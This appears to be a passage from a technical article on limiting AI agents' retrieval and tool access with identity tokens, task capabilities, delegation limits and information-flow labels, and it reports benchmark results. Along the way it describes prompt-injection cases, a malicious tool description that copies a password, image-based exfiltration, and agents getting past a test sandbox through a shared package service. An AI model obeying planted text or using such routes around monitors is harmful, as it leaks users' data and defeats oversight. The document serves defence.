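A monitor controls only the calls that pass through it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the test environment restricted their direct connections. But a shared service that fetched software packages could make outside requests for them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. In a retrieval system, the equivalent gap would be a second route to the database, such as a tool that runs code with the database password.

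The check also has to run just before the agent acts. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mail tool that sends whatever text the model gives it. The same code can come with a description that tells the model to use a fixed template or one that tells it to copy a password into the message, so a reviewer who inspects only the code before installation can't tell the two tools apart.

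Their system checks each call just before it runs, comparing the call's effects with what the user's request authorises and tracing whether untrusted text influenced the call. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, while task completion fell by at most three percentage points. The formal guarantee covers only a stricter version, which the team did not test, because the tested version could restore a call that one of its two checks had blocked.

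### Searching with the user's identity

If an assistant searches with a service account, the index can't tell a clerk from the head of personnel. The alternative is to search on the user's behalf:

1. The clerk logs in to the assistant, and the login service issues a token, a signed record of who she is.
2. When the agent proposes a search, the harness exchanges that token for one that works only at the index and identifies both the clerk and the agent.
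3. The index looks up the clerk's rights and filters before ranking.

OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act for a user, already supports this exchange. The permission gate in the OGX experiment also relied on the user's attributes, and it stopped every leak between departments.

OAuth's permissions are coarse, though. A permission such as "files.read" covers every file the clerk can open, whatever she has asked the agent to do. Surapani and colleagues note that it doesn't record the task's purpose or which documents the task concerns. A token can also outlive the task, or expire halfway through a long one.

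### Capabilities for one task

A capability is a token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. An agent that can act only through its capabilities has no standing rights for an attacker to misuse. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system that requires a capability for every call.

The agent proposes a tool call and states its purpose. A policy engine checks seven conditions, including whether the operator allows that purpose and whether the agent has completed the required earlier steps. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token for one action on one resource in one session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

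The model generates the declared purpose itself, so the declaration is weak evidence. Checking the values in the call is more useful. The operator marks the sensitive ones, such as the recipient of a payment. The engine refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in an email the agent has read, but allows it if the user's request also contains the recipient. An operator could protect the index name in a search the same way, so that a customer's complaint couldn't cause an agent working on pump faults to search the finance index.

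Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks to which they added 51 harmless tasks.

| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7 of 97 |
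| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 3 of 51 |

The last column is the net difference in completed tasks. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a model call takes seconds. The researchers ran each test once. They wrote the policies by hand from the tool and task descriptions and froze the policies before the tests, but a company usually couldn't read its users' tasks in advance.

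The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used values the policy left unprotected, used fields it left unlabelled, or targeted only the wording of the answer. Attacks on the answer matter most for retrieval, because an assistant can show a salary on screen without making a tool call that the gateway could refuse.

### Rights that shrink when an agent delegates

Restrictions often disappear when one agent restates a task for another. DelegateGuard, which Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, described in October 2026, keeps them in a record that the agents can't edit. Trusted code turns the user's request into a grant that lists the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and the number of further handoffs. When an agent passes work on, the new grant must satisfy

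labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent), operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent), destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's, and the number of remaining handoffs must drop.

In the manager's case, the first grant would cover the manuals and finance files but not the personnel files. The agent that looks up repair costs then can't look up technicians' pay, even if the lead agent doesn't pass on the restriction. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so an agent waiting in a queue can't carry on with a task the manager has called off.

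The monitor blocked all 45 prepared violations and none of the 45 matching legitimate actions. This mainly confirms that the code follows its rules, because each violation needed something outside the grant. Each check took one to two microseconds.

In a more realistic test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it, while all the legitimate tasks succeeded. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

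Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor that ignores the content and amount of a message must treat a harmless message and a leak the same way if they have the same holder, purpose, labels and destination. If it permits harmless comments to a public page, it also permits such a comment containing a secret. In another test, a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped these leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

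### Labels that follow retrieved text

Information-flow control attaches a label to each text and carries it over to whatever the model writes after reading that text. In FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers describe in Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a confidentiality label lists who may read a text. The model's output may draw on everything in its input, so

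readers(output) = readers(text₁) ∩ readers(text₂) ∩ …

and the system may send the output through an exit only if

recipients(exit) ⊆ readers(output)

Suppose the finance officer and the managing director can read the valve budget, while the finance officer and a supplier can read the supplier's email. Once the model has read both, only the finance officer can read what it writes. The system therefore refuses an image request to the supplier's server. It also refuses to send the managing director a summary of the budget, even one that uses nothing from the email.

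A second label marks each text as trusted or untrusted. One of Costa and colleagues' rules bars an agent from taking consequential actions, such as sending a message, once it has read untrusted text. A single outside email can therefore stop the agent from finishing legitimate work.

FIDES reduces this problem by storing the email where the main model can't see it. A separate model without tools reads it and can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The main model can then check whether the email contains a meeting request without reading any instructions planted in it.

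On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its label rules and never with them. The cost in completed tasks was high, even without an attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no label rules | Ordinary agent, label rules | FIDES, label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
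| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with the hidden texts. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other tasks, such as following payment instructions in a file, failed because the rules forbade them.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also studies labels that can only tighten. It proves that no further reading can lift a block caused by such a label. Its system instead lets the agent start an isolated copy of itself, which reads the untrusted text and returns one value from a fixed list, leaving the original agent's label unchanged. Alternatively, a person or a set rule can approve one exact call, and the approval doesn't carry over to the next.

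The system also checks the expected label before a call runs. This matters when a tool reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because a check based on the agent's current label would detect the file only after the email was sent. In 1,320 protected runs, the team observed no successful attacks, and agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks. The isolated copy can still return a false value if that value is on the list.

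### Three cases

A company that adopted only one of these mechanisms would still be open to some of the harms of query-time attacks. The table compares how the mechanisms handle a clerk who asks for salaries she isn't allowed to see, a planted instruction that makes an assistant search its user's mail, and a user who slowly copies an index she is allowed to read.

| Mechanism | Clerk asks for salaries | Planted text searches mail | User copies an index |
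|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Task-bound capability | Stops it only if the grant respects her rights | Stops it if the task doesn't need mail | Slows it at most |
| Shrinking rights | Stops it only if the first grant respects her rights | Stops a second agent from gaining mail access that the first lacked | No effect |
| Labels on text | Keep salaries out of the answer, if the system checks answers | Keep the mail from reaching the outsider | No effect |

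The clerk's case shows why a task limit can't replace the user's identity. Her request defines the task, and answering it requires the salary records. A system that worked only from the request would grant access to them. The search should therefore cover only

{d : P(u, d) = permit and d ∈ T}

where P(u, d) is the user's permission for chunk d, as before, and T is the set of chunks that the task may use.

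Whether a grant limited to the task blocks the planted instruction depends on the task. If the finance officer asked about a pump manual, a grant limited to manuals stops the mail search. If she asked for a summary of the day's mail, the task needs that search, and only a label on the retrieved text can keep the text from reaching the outsider. The system must apply the label rule to the answer too, since EchoLeak sent data out through an image in the answer. Costa and colleagues tested checks only on tool calls, although their design also allows checks on answers.

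A malicious link is harder to handle. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's own messages are trustworthy, but SearchLeak's query arrived as the victim's message, so a system that derived the grant from it would permit the mail search. Marking text from links as untrusted would prevent this. Without that marking, the reader list on the victim's mail would still block the image request to the attacker's server.

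None of the four mechanisms stops the user who copies an index, because each of her searches is legitimate. AgentCap limits the number of calls per token, but she can get a new token for the next question. DelegateGuard doesn't account for quantity. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on accumulated reading among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. The company therefore still needs a query budget. APPA's rules can use a running total, such as money spent, so they could probably enforce a budget based on the number of different chunks retrieved.

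### Saying in advance what a task needs

Apart from the user's identity, everything used to limit an agent's searches depends on someone describing the task or the data correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that an Android developer can declare an app's permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent gets a new task in ordinary language with every request, and may discover halfway through what else it needs. Words such as "sensitive" have no fixed meaning that a program can check. A language model can translate a request into rules, but nobody can yet guarantee that the rules match what the user meant.

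Small errors in a grant can have large effects. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside address "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks got through. When they described the purpose too broadly, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a rule in one of their own policies that made it impossible to delete a customer, because one condition required a permission that another excluded.

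Rules written by a model can also be too narrow. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks under Progent's model-generated rules and 78.4% under AgentCap's handwritten policies. Progent's rules often allowed only the values that the model had predicted.

A company could start with a search template for each kind of task. The template for support questions would let the agent search the manuals for one product line, and the template for purchasing questions would let it search the manuals and finance files. The support worker who needs three chunks might then search a few hundred instead of 900. That is still far more than the worker needs, but it keeps most of the index out of reach of a planted instruction. A manager can also review a short list of templates.

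### When the agent has to explore

The objection to tight limits is that an agent is useful because it can find out what it needs along the way. When the manager asks whether she can afford to replace a batch of pumps, nobody knows yet that a particular valve is to blame. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, provide strong evidence for this objection. They wrote 60 tasks that require changes of plan and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a web page that asks the agent to log in. These are results with GPT-4o:

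| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools before the task starts | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates the access rules during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks changes to the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

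In AgentDojo, by contrast, only 6 of the 97 tasks require a change of plan, so AgentCap's small losses there probably understate its losses on open-ended work. The new benchmark may overstate the losses to expect in practice, though, because the researchers told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, whereas a real agent could ask when it reached a limit.

The objection is strongest against limits that fix the agent's whole plan at the start. Exploration is mostly reading, so an operator can let an agent read fairly widely within the user's rights while strictly limiting where the text may go. Web searches need the strict limits too, because a query can reveal what the agent has just read.

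The more an agent can read, the more a planted instruction can make it retrieve, so the most sensitive sources should still require a specific reason. In the manager's case, the agent could search the manuals freely and ask her once before opening the finance files. She is more likely to read one question per task than a request to confirm every search.
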